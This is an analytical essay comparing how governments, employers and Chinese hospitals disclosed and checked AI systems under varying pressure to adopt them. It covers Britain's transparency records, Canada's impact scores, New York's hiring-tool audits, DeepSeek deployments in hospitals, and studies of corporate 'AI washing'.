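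In January 2025 the government adopted its AI Opportunities Action Plan. That month PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that there were 33 records, only 18 of them from central government, the part the mandate covered. Its reporter asked Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department, whether the department was having to push others to comply.

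Members of Parliament put the same point to officials on 30 January. Sarah Munby, then the technology department's most senior official, agreed that there was "more to do on transparency", and added that a government that was not "demonstrably trustworthy" would become a "blocker of progress" for AI. Hegseth had used "blockers" to mean tests and approvals, but the obstacle Munby described was a public with no reason to trust the tools. On her view, a department that wants to adopt AI quickly should want good checks. Her argument is sound where people can refuse to use a service, but weaker for benefits claimants, who cannot go elsewhere.

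The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) followed in March. The committee found that too few departments were reporting and that the technology department had to do more to show that its assurance of high-risk AI was robust. It also wanted successful pilots to spread, and complained that nobody was systematically collecting what departments had learned from pilots. This matters for safety as well as efficiency, because a department that never hears about another department's failed pilot may repeat it.

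The committee had a lot of evidence of a skills shortage. About half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, technical architects earned about £30,000 a year more in the private sector, and 70% of the surveyed bodies named recruiting and keeping AI staff as a barrier to adoption. Testing an AI system takes the same people who could build one, so a department without them may adopt AI slowly and check it badly even without government pressure.

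Then the number of records rose quickly. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 in May 2025, including 53 added in the previous twelve months. In July, Clark (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Public Sector*, that there were over 70. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has since collected 136 records from 73 public bodies. Ministers did not always have the current count. In November 2025, Murray (2025) told Parliament in *Public Sector* that there were "over 36", about half the number Clark had given in July.

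According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every tool within the standard's scope that they had identified as of March that year. These records leave out tools that departments started using after March 2025, the months when ministers were pushing hardest for AI adoption. They also leave out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that run many public services, although the mandate covers those that deal with the public. The service nonetheless called the records "a full picture" of how central government uses data and algorithms.

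Disclosure improved while the pressure to adopt AI was growing, the opposite of what we would expect if pressure simply reduced disclosure. This may be because the Government Digital Service ran sessions to help public bodies find their tools and write the records, and because a parliamentary committee was asking for the numbers. But officials write the records about their own tools and can do so after launch. They did not have to run any tests to publish the 92 records added between January 2025 and April 2026.

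A control over spending would be stronger, because it could stop a project. The technology department told the committee that it was tightening its controls on spending for high-risk AI, and the committee asked for an update within six months. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a progress letter of 18 May 2026, lists delays to most of the recommendations it covers, with several deadlines moved from January to the autumn. The list does not include the recommendation on transparency and spending controls, so the letter does not show whether the stronger controls are working. The department reported that it had completed its update on skills, but the committee wrote again in June, and Mian (2026), Munby's successor, replied by describing workforce reforms, some of them still to come.

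A second committee came closer to blaming pressure directly. In *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed "hype" among the barriers to digital government. They said that claims such as a supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving confused and demoralised civil servants, and encouraged a belief that "over-optimism, rather than achievement and honesty, will be rewarded". One would expect that belief to spoil risk assessments, since an honest assessor has to report bad news. But the MPs were writing about digital programmes in general, and did not show that any official had softened an assessment of AI.

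### Canada's points system

Canada bases its safeguards on a system's score in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It requires federal officials to complete the assessment before they use a system to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. They must also publish the result.

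Officials fill in a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the people the decision affects. Each answer carries points, and the total becomes a percentage of the maximum. A second set of questions covers what the team has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting outsiders or testing the data for bias. If the team earns at least 80% of the points available on the second set, it can take 15% off its impact score.

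| **Score** | **Level** | **Examples of what the directive requires** |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I, little impact | A basic explanation of the decision |
| 26–50% | II, moderate | Review by a qualified expert |
| 51–75% | III, high | The same, and a human makes the final decision |
| 76–100% | IV, very high | The same, and the Treasury Board approves the system |

A system that scores 54% falls in level III, so a person must make each final decision. If the team earns the discount, the system drops to level II and may make final decisions itself. This rewards the team for taking care, and an official cannot simply declare a tool harmless, as an American manager almost can. But the project's own staff answer the questions, and near a boundary a few generous answers could change the system's level. Researchers could look for scores that bunch just below 50%, as Fisman and Wang did with Chinese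 death ceilings.

By the spring of 2024 departments had published only about twenty assessments, while a register compiled by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University listed about 300 AI and automated tools in Canadian government. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the directive does not cover tools such as a chatbot that helps staff search documents, and it exempted systems that departments had bought before April 2020. The exemption also helps explain why some assessments came late. The immigration department began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, but published its assessment in early 2022, when it extended the system to other countries. The assessment could therefore influence the expansion but not the original decision to launch.

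### New York City, where nobody ordered adoption

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to private employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the previous year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares the selection rates of different groups. If a tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

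The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a very poor result may keep using the tool as long as it posts the result. The audit uses real data, so it is more than a formality, but its effect depends on embarrassment and on the risk that a rejected applicant will use the figures in court. That risk also gives employers a reason not to post them.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers did not conclude that the 95% of employers without a posted audit had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer without a posted audit may use no AI, have decided that its tool does not count, or be ignoring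 the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers named this state "null compliance".

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law in a report published in December 2025. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints, and received two in the law's first two years. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

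The gap between one and 17 is the most useful figure in the New York evidence because both groups looked at the same employers. It suggests that at least part of the apparent compliance was due to a lack of checking. The 17 are only potential violations, though, because the auditors also could not determine whether every tool fell under the law.

### How the four compare

| | **Push to adopt AI** | **Who decides whether the rules apply** | **Who verifies** | **What was missing** |
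|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | A general ambition | The organisation using the system | Nobody routinely; national auditors tested nine algorithms | A known risk assessment for 54% of systems in use or on trial |
| **Britain** | Strong since January 2025 | The department, with central help | A central team and Parliament, for publication | Most records until 2025; those of many arm's-length bodies since |
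| **Canada** | Moderate | A score from the project team's answers | An outside expert, from level II upwards | Assessments for many known tools, some of them exempt |
| **New York City** | None from the city | The employer | A paid auditor; a city department that acts on complaints | Posted audits for 373 of 391 employers |

New York's employers had no government order to adopt AI, yet hardly any of them posted evidence of a check. The Dutch gaps arose under mild pressure, and most British departments ignored the transparency standard before ministers launched their plan. So checks can be weak without pressure to adopt AI, though pressure could still make them worse. In New York, a lack of verification may be enough to leave an assessment with little substance, while in Washington, where verification is also weak, pressure may do additional damage.

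New York is also an imperfect example of a place without pressure to adopt AI. No government coerces employers there to adopt it, but they still face pressure to copy their competitors, and vendors still promise them savings.

The ranking by pressure in the table is a rough judgement, and the gaps are measured in different units. The Dutch figure counts assessments, the British and Canadian figures count published documents, and the New York figure counts employers who may have had nothing to publish, so correlating pressure with missing checks across the four cases would be meaningless. Wider evidence has the same limits. Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many that were hard to find or uninformative, but an agency with a poor statement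 may still have tested its AI well.

The main similarity is that in the Netherlands and New York, as in the American agencies, the people who want to use a tool also judge whether it is risky enough for the strict rules, and usually nobody checks their answer. Canada's score limits that discretion but doesn't remove it. This arrangement is older than the push for AI and would produce weak checks whenever people had almost any reason to cut corners, such as saving time or avoiding embarrassment. Pressure to adopt AI gives them another reason.

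Missing disclosures may also have other explanations. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD study that attributed them, around the world, to incapable institutions, political reluctance, cybersecurity fears and vendors' intellectual property. France's family benefits agency at first refused to release the code of its welfare-scoring algorithm because that would "give fraudsters the keys". Missing disclosures may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect, as with American law enforcement agencies.

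Mark and Morison also argue that the United States, the European Union and China have all softened their regulation since 2024 in favour of innovation. If so, a country that now serves as a comparison because it puts little pressure on organisations to adopt AI may not stay that way, which makes the earlier baselines more useful. The Dutch baseline is the best because every organisation replied and the auditors asked specific questions. The auditors could put the same questions to the same organisations again, separate systems in use from trials, and compare organisations whose ministers have since set AI targets with those whose ministers have not. They could also test a sample of the systems, as they did in 2022, to check the quality of the assessments behind the answers.

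## What Chinese hospitals and listed companies disclosed, and what they did

Hospitals and companies also publicise AI that they don't have to list in any register. They choose what to mention on their websites, on social media and in reports to investors, so an announcement alone is weak evidence of how they use the AI or how well they check it. Researchers can learn more by comparing announcements with a second source, such as published trials of the same model or a company's patents and payroll. Several groups have done this in China, where hospitals rushed to announce that they were adopting DeepSeek in early 2025 and listed companies have discussed AI extensively in their annual reports.

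### Fifty-eight deployments

For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a ranking of China's top 100 hospitals and searched each one's official website and account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, for posts about DeepSeek up to 28 June 2025. They counted a deployment only if the hospital said it had installed the model and gave some detail about its use, performance, risks or management. They did not count plans or training courses. One researcher coded the posts and a second checked every entry. The two disagreed on 23 of 348 decisions and settled these between them.

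They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first came on 10 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. By 10 March there were 37, in 33 hospitals.

Most hospitals intended the model for more than low-risk office work. They intended 35 of the 58 deployments (60%) to help doctors reach a diagnosis and 23 (40%) to recommend treatments or medicines. Many deployments had several purposes, with half intended for clinical notes and nearly half for booking appointments.

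| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments, out of 58 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which DeepSeek model it used | 26 | 45% |
| That it had assessed the system before deployment | 21 | 36% |
| Any result of the assessment | 13 | 22% |
| Any risk | 5 | 9% |
| The data and methods behind the result | 0 | 0% |

Jiang and colleagues coded each item as "yes" or "no or not mentioned", so a hospital that tested DeepSeek for two weeks but announced only the launch is coded the same as one that tested nothing. If the 21 claims are true, hospitals assessed between 36% and 100% of the deployments. Hospitals write these posts mainly for patients, who rarely want to read about validation data, and Jiang and colleagues add that confidentiality agreements may have kept some details private.

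They still believe that most hospitals deployed the model without a comprehensive assessment, because there was so little time. That is a reasonable inference for February, when a hospital would have had three weeks, including the Spring Festival holiday, to obtain hardware, install the model, connect it to its own systems and test it on realistic cases. It is weaker for hospitals that announced in May or June, and some early ones may have announced a pilot before they started testing.

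A few hospitals disclosed more. Fudan University's children's hospital said it had set up an evaluation framework to monitor how the model assisted with clinical decisions, but gave no details. Five hospitals listed safeguards such as selecting the training data. Only one of the 48 said that the doctor remained ultimately responsible, perhaps because the others took this for granted.

Private testing would protect a hospital's own patients but does little for other hospitals. As in the earlier triage example, smaller hospitals can adopt a top hospital's confidence without seeing its unpublished results.

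### Accuracy in the posts and in the journals

Hospitals reported accuracy figures for 12 deployments, from 90% to 100% for diagnosis and from 85% to 95% for treatment recommendations. Jiang and colleagues compared these with 27 published studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases. In those studies, its diagnoses were right 62% to 89% of the time when checked against a known answer and scored 75.5% to 92.5% when clinicians graded them. For treatment, the range was about 64% to 87%.

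Hospitals had legitimate reasons for scoring higher. Some adapted the model to a narrow task, such as recognising a tissue sample with no disease in it, for which one hospital reported 100%. But a hospital that measured 70% accuracy would probably not have published the figure, so the published figures are likely to be the best ones. Outsiders also can't judge them without knowing the number of cases. If the model gets 19 of 20 cases right, a hospital can truthfully report 95%, but the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

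The journal studies are not a reliable standard for comparison either. The median study tested 21 cases, 22 of the 27 studies used simulated patients, and none examined a system that a hospital had installed. In a later review, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence on DeepSeek in medicine was still mostly low-quality and based on simulations. Only two of the 27 studies appeared before April 2025, so hospitals in the first wave could not have relied on published evidence. Any evidence behind the February decisions must have come from the hospitals' own tests or from vendors.

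The two sources differ most on risk. Thirteen of the 27 studies reported that DeepSeek made inappropriate recommendations, while hospitals mentioned that risk for one of 58 deployments.

Hospitals that use "DeepSeek" may be running quite different models. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed hospitals' WeChat posts from the first two months. Of the six top hospitals that gave the model's size, five ran the full version, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Only two of ten hospitals at various other levels did. The rest used versions with 32 or 70 billion parameters, which are cheaper to run but reason somewhat less well. Good test results for the full model at a famous Beijing hospital are therefore poor evidence of how well a smaller version works in a county town.

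### "Too fast, too soon"

The best-known criticism came from Wong Tien Yin, an eye specialist who heads Tsinghua University's medical schools, and his co-authors, who warned in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) that Chinese hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". At least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models in diagnosis and decision support by early March 2025, according to *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star.

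Wong and his co-authors were worried that doctors would trust plausible but false answers. Doctors who did not trust the answers would have to check them themselves, sometimes when a patient needed a quick decision. Most hospitals installed the model on their own machines to protect patients' data, but this made each hospital responsible for security, and many lack the expertise. Wong and his co-authors also warned about patients with complex illnesses who consult AI at home without a clinician overseeing the advice. These are expert judgements, and they did not measure how often such problems occurred.

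Wong told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the chain of training, evaluating, testing and monitoring medical AI "has not been clearly defined". If so, a hospital that wanted to check DeepSeek properly would have struggled to find out how, even without pressure to move quickly. Wong considers medical AI essential for China and fears that a tragic accident could set it back by years.

Delaying the adoption of AI can also harm patients, especially in the countryside. The Wire China cites a 2020 study in which as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. In another study, Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, correctly diagnosed asthma and unstable angina 77% of the time, against 25% for doctors in the small city of Luohe. But Ernie Bot also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs at high rates.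 Diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure these errors, and accuracy was almost the only thing that hospitals reported about DeepSeek. The shortage of good doctors is also a weaker reason for the top 100 hospitals to adopt AI quickly, because they have some of the best doctors in the country.

### How much of it was real

Some of the 58 systems may never have been used to treat a patient. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital can deploy a model without making full use of it. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises reporting by the Chinese outlet Leiphone on "all-in-one machines", servers that come with DeepSeek installed. Sellers told Leiphone that enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten after the early rush, and that only one leading vendor had made repeat sales. Firms in the business often advertised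 a deployment before doing the adaptation work.

Ding concluded that the early buyers, mostly state-owned companies and local governments, bought the machines as a formality. Hospital leaders often asked no questions when vendors demonstrated them. In large hospitals the machines might not have supported enough users at once, and in small ones the existing computer systems were too old. These are salespeople's accounts of one product, and a hospital could install DeepSeek without buying an all-in-one machine. But they suggest that some of the announced systems belong in the bottom row of the earlier two-by-two table.

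Hospitals' claims about benefits need the same caution. Chen and Miao's enthusiastic letter to a medical journal, *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), reported a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. The figure closely matches a claim by a hospital in Xuzhou, quoted in The Wire China, that robots calling patients had cut seven hours of staff work to ten minutes. If that claim is the source, one hospital's publicity entered the research literature within weeks.

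By late 2026 it had become harder to argue that the systems were just for show. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that more hospitals are developing their own language models. According to Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026), AI prompts now appear in the software that doctors at some community health centres already use. Tens of thousands of grassroots doctors use a health app from Ant Group, a financial technology company, and the app had served more than 5 million residents by mid-August.

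Both outlets belong to the state, which wants the programme to succeed, and their evidence of benefit is weak. Xinhua reports, for example, that an AI-assisted campaign in the city of Wuxi found cancer at much higher rates in the high-risk groups it selected than in the general population. A questionnaire that picked out elderly smokers would also find higher rates. To show that AI helped, Wuxi would have to compare the campaign's results with those from groups selected without AI.

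### The state, the neighbours and a free model

The state had signalled what it wanted before the wave of deployments began. In 2024 the National Health Commission's *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, a reference guide to uses of AI in health care, set out 84 applications. Its entry on reading medical images lists earlier diagnosis, less work for doctors and lower labour costs as benefits, and does not mention testing. The guide only offered options, though, and hospitals could ignore it. By the end of June 2025, 52 of the top 100 hospitals had disclosed no DeepSeek deployment that met the review's criteria, which would be unlikely under an effective order to adopt.

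Firm targets came in November 2025, when five government bodies called for AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment to be basically universal in primary care by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). These targets cannot have caused a rush nine months earlier, although hospital leaders may have guessed that similar targets were coming.

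Jiang and colleagues think social media also made hospitals adopt AI quickly to avoid looking technologically backward. Vendors encouraged hospitals to copy one another. According to The Wire China, they typically offered their services free to leading hospitals, then displayed these "clients" to smaller hospitals, which would have to pay. A smaller hospital might take a leading hospital's adoption as a sign of quality, when the leading hospital may have accepted the product because it was free. No one has measured how many hospitals reasoned this way.

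DeepSeek was free for commercial use. Before 2025, cost, licensing and the need for infrastructure had kept language models out of hospitals, and removing some of these obstacles for every hospital at once would produce a wave of adoption even if no hospital cared what ministers wanted or what neighbouring hospitals did. But Lv and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the full version costs at least 2 million yuan (about $280,000) a year, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 yuan for the version with 32 billion parameters. One of Lv's co-authors works for a company that builds such systems for hospitals, so the team knows the market but also has a commercial interest in it. Hospitals still had to find money to run a free model, and their leaders must have expected something in return.

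The release of the free model probably best explains the timing of the wave. Rivalry between hospitals is a plausible reason for its speed, and the state's encouragement gave hospitals a reason to announce their adoption. Nobody has separated the effects of the three. Hospitals in other countries could download the same model on the same day, so a researcher could compare adoption in China with adoption in countries where the government was not promoting AI in health care.

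Even a good explanation of why hospitals adopted DeepSeek would not show whether pressure weakened their checks, because there is no baseline. If the same hospitals had stated an assessment for 36% of the software they installed in 2023, the DeepSeek figure would be normal for them. A rough test of whether haste was the problem is to check whether posts about the 37 deployments from the first month mention an assessment less often than posts about the 21 that followed.

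Jiang and colleagues partly blame a gap in the law. Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly bind the companies that provide models and place few direct duties on the hospitals that install and use them. By their account, hospitals checked poorly, or said little about their checks, because nobody required more.

### Rules after the rush

Guidance for hospitals came after most of the deployments. On 29 March 2025, experts convened by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences published a consensus on deploying DeepSeek, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Health Commission's *《医学人工智能治理综合评价指标体系》解读*, a commentary on the city's measures for governing medical AI. By then hospitals had made at least 37 of the 58 deployments. The National Health Commission (2025) put "promoting" before "regulating" in the title of its November opinions on AI in health care.

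In August 2026 China issued guidelines on AI-assisted diagnosis that go much further. *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026), from the Italian Trade Agency's Beijing office, says they require rigorous clinical validation before any system assists a doctor's diagnosis. Hospitals must also set up independent ethics committees to review software updates, and tell patients about the AI. If that summary is accurate, the clear duty to test came 18 months after the first hospital announced it was using DeepSeek. China still has no single law on AI in health care, according to the Chambers legal guide *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). Diagnostic decision support is a category of medical device, but a general model that a hospital installs and adapts does not fit neatly into it.

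Hospitals can also use an outside tester. The Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *医疗人工智能应用评测体系简介* describes a centre that runs standard medical tasks on a model, scores the answers and has experts review them. The user applies and gives the centre access to the model, so a hospital could submit the version it runs, as American hospitals do for Leapfrog's test. But the centre uses its own shared data, which may not represent the hospital's patients, and it has so far completed its tests only for chest surgery.

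Researchers could repeat the WeChat review to study the effect of the 2026 guidelines. The push to adopt AI has continued, so if they found many more published test results, the new duty would be the most likely cause. That would suggest that the lack of such a duty was a large part of the original problem. The researchers would have to read the published results themselves, because hospitals will have learned to state that they did an assessment.

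### Measuring talk against action

Researchers who study companies look instead at whether the AI exists at all. Because AI washing is hard to observe directly, they compare how much a company talks about AI with evidence that real AI work should leave behind.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, counted AI words in the annual reports of companies listed in mainland China and compared them with the companies' AI patents. They estimated, for each year from 2015 to 2020,

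AI words = a + b × AI patents + controls + residual

with words and patents both in logarithms and with controls for things like size, profitability and industry. The first part of the formula predicts how much a company with those patents would normally talk about AI. The residual is the talk left over. If the formula predicts 20 mentions for a machine maker and its report contains 90, the residual is large and positive, and Xu and colleagues treat the company as an AI washer if its residuals average above zero over the period.

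They then checked whether this measure was associated with anything suspicious. Companies with about 2.7 times as many AI mentions as predicted were 3.7 percentage points more likely to receive a government innovation subsidy the next year and 1.3 points more likely to commit a regulatory violation. After allowing for whether a company already had a subsidy or a violation, the differences shrank to 1.9 and 0.7 points. Formal inquiries by regulators were no more common the next year, but slightly more common the year after.

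Xu and colleagues conclude that the companies deceived the state and got money for it. They may be right, which would be direct evidence that government support rewards ceremonial adoption. But a company that wins a grant for an honest AI project will also write about it years before it has a patent. The violations were not specifically about AI, so the measure may partly reflect aggressive managers, who boast and break rules for the same reasons. The effects are also small.

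The main finding is that, before 2021, companies with excess talk borrowed more cheaply than others, by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. After China's 14th Five-Year Plan put AI first among its scientific priorities that year, the gap narrowed to between 0.10 and 0.15 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the change to lenders, who examined AI claims more closely once AI mattered more. A national push may therefore have made empty talk less profitable in the loan market while subsidies kept it worthwhile. But the gap had already begun to narrow in 2020, so the plan may not explain the whole change.

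### Slides, payrolls and American earnings calls

Because companies can be restrained in their wording and still exaggerate in pictures, Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, used an AI model that reads both images and text. It scored the reports and investor slides of about 2,300 Chinese companies from 2018 to mid-2025 for exaggeration. A chart showing a specific design or measured result that matched the text scored near zero, and stock pictures beside grand claims scored near one. On 500 documents, the scores correlated at 0.81 with human ratings. To measure action, Wen and Guo combined the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and similar assets, and the share of pay going to research staff.

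Companies' talk about AI did not predict their actions over the following year, and the gap between the two was wider among companies that found it hard to raise money. Wen and Guo flagged 12.4% of their quarterly observations as AI washing, meaning that a company was in the top 30% of its industry for talk and in the bottom half for later investment. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15% of observations (30% of 50%) would meet this definition by chance. Similarly, the residuals in Xu and colleagues' formula average zero by design, so some companies would have positive residuals even if every company were honest. Both methods can be used to rank companies, but neither measures how common AI washing is.

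Similar gaps appear where no government was ordering companies to adopt AI. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, studied 721 American public companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to 2024. Li measured talk using managers' prepared remarks on quarterly calls with investors, keeping only passages about AI that the company was developing itself. Li measured action as the share of jobs that involved AI, based on employees' online résumés. Talk did not predict AI hiring, even two years later. It raised the share price in the days around the call, but over the next 180 trading days only the companies with real AI staff did better. Managers whose wealth depended more on the share price were more likely to talk more about AI without hiring for it.

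So investors' enthusiasm and executives' pay are enough to produce AI washing. To attribute the gap between talk and action in China to Beijing, researchers would have to show that it is larger than it would otherwise have been. The American and Chinese studies measure talk and action too differently to compare the size of the gap in the two countries. The link with subsidies is the Chinese evidence that points most clearly to the state.

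Companies can also talk honestly about AI they are not using. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined 26,279 AI passages in the official filings of large American companies. The share that described AI in actual use fell from about 26% in 2017–2022 to 13% in 2023–2025. Reports of use per filing more than tripled, but other mentions of AI grew faster. Karasan warns that these other passages may describe risks or investments, and that disclosure text alone cannot establish a company's motives.

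### What patents and payrolls miss

All these measures of action are better at detecting companies that build AI than companies that buy it. A retailer that rents a chatbot to answer its customers has no AI patents and may have no AI staff. Xu and colleagues left out the software industry to test whether trade secrets could distort their results, and the results were similar, but this test does not address bought or free AI. Wen and Guo's measure can also overstate action on AI, because a company with many researchers and excellent battery patents would score well without using any AI.

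Suppose a top hospital that has no AI patents and has hired no AI specialists installs DeepSeek, connects it to patients' records, and announces this on WeChat. By Li's or Xu's method, it would look like an AI washer even though the model was suggesting diagnoses to its doctors. A researcher who treated that score as a sign of harmless boasting would wrongly classify some of the most exposed patients as safe.

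None of the company studies looked at safety checks. They are evidence of ceremonial adoption, which endangers few people on its own unless a company exaggerates what its product can do. A driver who believes an exaggerated advertisement, for example, may take his hands off the wheel. Only the hospital review bears directly on safety. It covers systems that hospitals said they had installed, mostly for decisions about patients, with little public information about how anyone had checked them.

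WeChat posts cannot show whether a hospital ran tests that it did not mention, but a visit might. Wen and Guo found that long-term investors such as pension funds tended to sell their shares in companies that talked a lot and did little, and that investors who made more site visits were better at spotting these companies. Someone who visited the 37 deployments with no stated assessment and asked for the test records could find out which hospitals had any.

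## Surveys, interviews and official investigations

Researchers have asked officials and teachers about the pressure they feel to use AI, and a few investigators have had the authority to demand documents, but nobody has yet visited hospitals across China to ask for their test records. A survey can measure pressure among hundreds of people, though it depends on what they notice and are willing to report. Investigators can read a programme's minutes and internal messages but learn about only that programme.

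### Canadian officials in 2022

*Making Sense of AI Benefits* (Madan and Ashok, 2024) analysed survey answers from 272 people who worked in or advised Canada's federal, provincial and municipal governments. Respondents rated what drove their organisation to adopt new technologies and how much they expected AI to benefit it. Madan and Ashok then estimated how strongly each kind of pressure was associated with expected benefits, controlling for the other pressures and the organisation's size, level of government and experience with AI.

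They describe two kinds of coercive pressure. One comes from above, through political mandates, changes of government and oversight bodies. The other comes from citizens, who expect public services to be as quick and personal as private ones. An agency cannot easily ignore these expectations, because it needs the public to see it as legitimate.

| Source of pressure | Link with expected benefits of AI | Link with pressure from consultants |
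|---|---|---|
| Citizens' demands | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Political mandates and oversight | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Competition and economic or demographic change (mimetic) | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Professional networks (normative) | 0.06 | 0.29 |

A figure of 0.21 means that respondents who were one standard deviation higher on that pressure rated AI's benefits about 0.21 standard deviations higher. All four links were statistically significant in the last column, but only the link for citizens' demands was significant in the middle column.

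Mandates may have seemed unimportant because there were hardly any. Madan and Ashok also interviewed 38 people, and a provincial chief information officer told them that no minister had ever said "you need to do ML" (machine learning). Another interviewee thought the government avoided getting excited about AI because the political risk was too great. The survey closed in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot show what happens when a government orders officials to hurry.

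The estimate for mandates is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from about −0.13 to 0.17, which overlaps the range for citizens' demands, from about 0.05 to 0.36. Citizens' demands may therefore not matter much more than mandates. The score for pressure from above also includes oversight bodies, so a respondent who rated it highly might have been thinking of a minister who wanted new technology or an auditor who wanted spending records. The two would probably affect a risk assessment in opposite ways.

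Respondents who thought consultants drove technology in their organisation also gave higher ratings to every other pressure. Madan and Ashok conclude that consultants generate the pressure, for example by pitching AI to politicians or by choosing which public needs to present to senior officials. Some interviewees supported this, describing decision-makers who read the hype in magazines and wanted the same for themselves. But the survey asked only one question about consultants, and people who tend to agree with statements about what drives change will agree with most of them, which could produce the same pattern. Madan and Ashok checked for this and found that no single factor explained more than 30% of the variation in answers, but that rules out only an extreme version of this bias.

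If consultants do add to the pressure, some apparent public demand for AI may have started with a firm that sells it. That would matter for safety if the same firm also helped to write the risk assessment, a possibility the survey did not cover.

### Chinese teachers in 2026

In China, where the state promotes AI in schools, Jia, Cui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 437 teachers, from primary schools to universities, about whether they intended to keep using generative AI (*The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress on Chinese teachers*). Each of the three kinds of institutional pressure was associated with a stronger intention. The association was 0.12 for policies and administrative expectations, 0.18 for professional norms and 0.21 for the example of colleagues and other schools. The associations were stronger for finding the tools useful (0.41) and being satisfied with them (0.36).

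The state's push had the weakest measured link, and peer pressure had a somewhat stronger one. This resembles how DeepSeek spread among Chinese hospitals, but the differences between the three pressures are small. The teachers volunteered online and reported their intentions, which may differ from what they did in class.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 15 of the teachers, and some described adoption for show. One said that teachers sometimes try AI "because it is fashionable" and then stop. Others described checking AI's output themselves. One used AI for ideas but always verified the information. Another, who had little intention of continuing to use AI, said that if they had to check everything again, "it may not actually save time."

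A teacher can stop using an AI tool whose output takes too long to check, unless her school expects her to keep using it. In that case, she must either spend the extra time or check less. Jia and colleagues did not ask teachers how often they verified AI's output, so their data cannot show whether teachers under more pressure verified it less.

### Research on the assessments themselves

Studies of responsible AI in public bodies come closer to the question, but the two main recent ones review existing research and don't measure pressure directly. In *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) narrowed 1,301 documents to 21 empirical studies of how public organisations put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice. For each measure an organisation took, they recorded the setting, the response it provoked and the result.

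In the three studies that covered impact assessments, the assessments improved transparency and the protection of personal data at the design stage. These gains eroded once organisations put the systems to use, because their cultures "prioritised documentation over action". In one fragmented organisation, audits made the system look more open to outsiders without making anyone accountable for it. Audits did support accountability in settings with stronger rules and more capacity.

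Training staff often helped them to interpret AI's output, but in several studies it also made them rely on AI more and oversee it less. Finland set up a multidisciplinary ethics board for a national AI programme, AuroraAI, but did so too late for the board to have much influence.

Gagua and colleagues attribute the drift in impact assessments mostly to organisational culture, not political pressure. In one of the three studies, from Denmark, they also recorded political shifts that forced front-line staff to go beyond what their institution could support, but they listed this separately from the drift. They searched for studies in March 2024, so the later orders cannot have caused the drift they found. Their evidence supports the view that assessments were already becoming paperwork, as Peters also suggested in a review of 24 studies.

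This is still an interpretation of other researchers' interpretations. The original studies rarely explained why a measure had its effect, so Gagua and colleagues had to infer the reason. Nine of the 21 studies came from Scandinavia, where governments may do better or worse than elsewhere.

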